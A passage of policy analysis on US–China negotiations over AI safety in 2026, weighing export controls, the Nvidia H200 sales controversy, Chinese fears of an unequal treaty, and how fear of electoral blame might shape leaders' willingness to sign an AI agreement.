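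*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position. Public opinion gives little reason to suspect that Trump feared a slowdown would be unpopular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55 percent of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump may have feared that a deal with China would be less popular than a slowdown in general, but respondents weren't asked about such a deal.

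### Whether Beijing would bargain in good faith

McGuire begins with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the only official AI dialogue of the Biden years. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He adds that China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments, and that its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which taught American and Soviet leaders to fear a catastrophe they might cause together.

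His remedy is "maximum pressure" through much tighter export controls. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks the controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would comply for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. In the meantime, he would accept a dialogue only about safety, not chips.

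McGuire thinks an agreement would be impossible to verify today but expects China to fear detection later. These views are consistent only if better AI makes inspection much easier, and someone would have to show how a model in California could find 8,000 chips in a disused factory. His plan also depends on Washington being willing to bargain once it is far ahead. Trump's stated reason for refusing to work with Xi was that the US is already ahead, so a bigger lead might make an agreement less likely. And under maximum pressure, China would race as hard as it could, whatever it had intended before.

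Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same failed meeting. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark says its results resembled his company's. Singer wants narrow talks on how to test models, in which neither side would share specialized biological knowledge or the methods testers use to extract sensitive data from a model.

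Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls the Geneva delegations mismatched. It treats this as a problem to solve, along with how the talks should handle open-source models, Chinese access to American models, and chip controls.

McGuire and Singer both support a narrow dialogue and reject trading chips for promises about safety. They disagree mostly about whether China's motives have changed enough for talks to achieve anything soon. Singer's proposal is much safer politically than Arden's cap. If China attended talks about testing and learned nothing, or lied about its results, an American president would have lost some time and perhaps some information, and opponents would find it hard to campaign on that.

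McGuire holds no elected office, so voters can't punish him for trusting China, but he still opposes an agreement. People can therefore refuse an agreement because they fear being cheated, even if they don't fear being blamed.

### The attack on chip sales

Trump has already made one large concession to China on AI. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. A group of Democratic senators called this a "colossal economic and national security failure." John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned that Beijing would use the chips for its military and surveillance.

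By late 2026 the critics had made other accusations. Lawmakers accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" to security risks, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). In *TIMELINE*, the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the Commerce Department of mishandling chip smuggling, but the department says it acted "strictly by the book." YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026) reports that Trump approved chip sales to China while his accounts traded Nvidia shares, and that the conflict-of-interest law does not apply to him.

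The approval had a date, a president who announced it and an obvious beneficiary, so critics in both parties could attack it before anyone showed that an H200 sold to China had done any harm. People who blamed haste for the AI break-ins had a much harder case to make. This is some evidence that concessions to a rival attract blame more easily than racing does. But part of the anger was about money and a company's influence, and a treaty that enriched nobody would not provoke that anger. A treaty's cap would also restrain the rival, whereas chip sales help it directly.

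In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened controls on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few of them. The new rules could be a response to blame or to what officials had learned about smuggling. They also came after the midterm elections, when the political danger to Republicans had just passed.

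### China's fear of an unequal deal

Xi could also be attacked for trusting a rival. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten controls on China's AI anyway. The November rules, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, will not have changed that expectation.

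McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions in arms control talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. On this view, the terms of an agreement can be as dangerous as cheating. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. An agreement to freeze each country's total computing power at present levels would therefore keep China behind even if neither side cheated.

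A limit on the size of any single training run would be more equal, because it would bind the leader first. It would also be what Trump objects to. Some Chinese experts still see room for an agreement. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

Xi doesn't face voters, but senior party members could accuse him of accepting an unequal treaty, a serious charge in a country that still resents the ones foreign powers imposed on it in the nineteenth century. They could base the accusation on the treaty's text alone, without an informant or the discovery of a hidden factory. A Chinese leader might therefore be blamed on the day he signed, even if the Americans never cheated.

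### What would show that blame mattered

These statements cannot establish that leaders act on the blame they expect, but private records might. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, provided the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, reported to Moscow that the president's brother Robert had refused to exchange letters about it, saying that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career.

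The Kennedys had other reasons for secrecy, including the feelings of Turkey and the other NATO allies. But when a leader accepts in private what he refuses in public, and his brother mentions his career, that is much better evidence of their motives than any speech. For an AI agreement, similar evidence might be a memo in which an adviser supports a treaty on its merits but recommends against it because of the polls. Historians will have to wait for such memos, because the public can request a president's records only five years after the president leaves office, and a president can keep some categories closed for twelve. Memoirs will appear sooner but are less reliable, since few authors admit to putting their careers ahead of the country.

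Timing is easier to study. Trump refused to work with Xi on AI five weeks before the midterms and reached the understanding on military AI 16 days after them, as we would expect if he feared voters. But he also publicly agreed to the incident channel less than six weeks before the elections. Senator Ted Cruz said in September that he hoped to move forward with AI legislation after the midterms, but busy legislators postpone many things until after an election.

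The US Senate could provide a better test, because only a third of its members face voters at a time. Suppose a president submits an AI treaty in early 2028. Senators running that November might oppose it more than colleagues from the same party and similar states who are not up for reelection until 2030 or 2032. If so, fear of blame is a likely reason, since Chinese cheating would be equally dangerous to all of their states.
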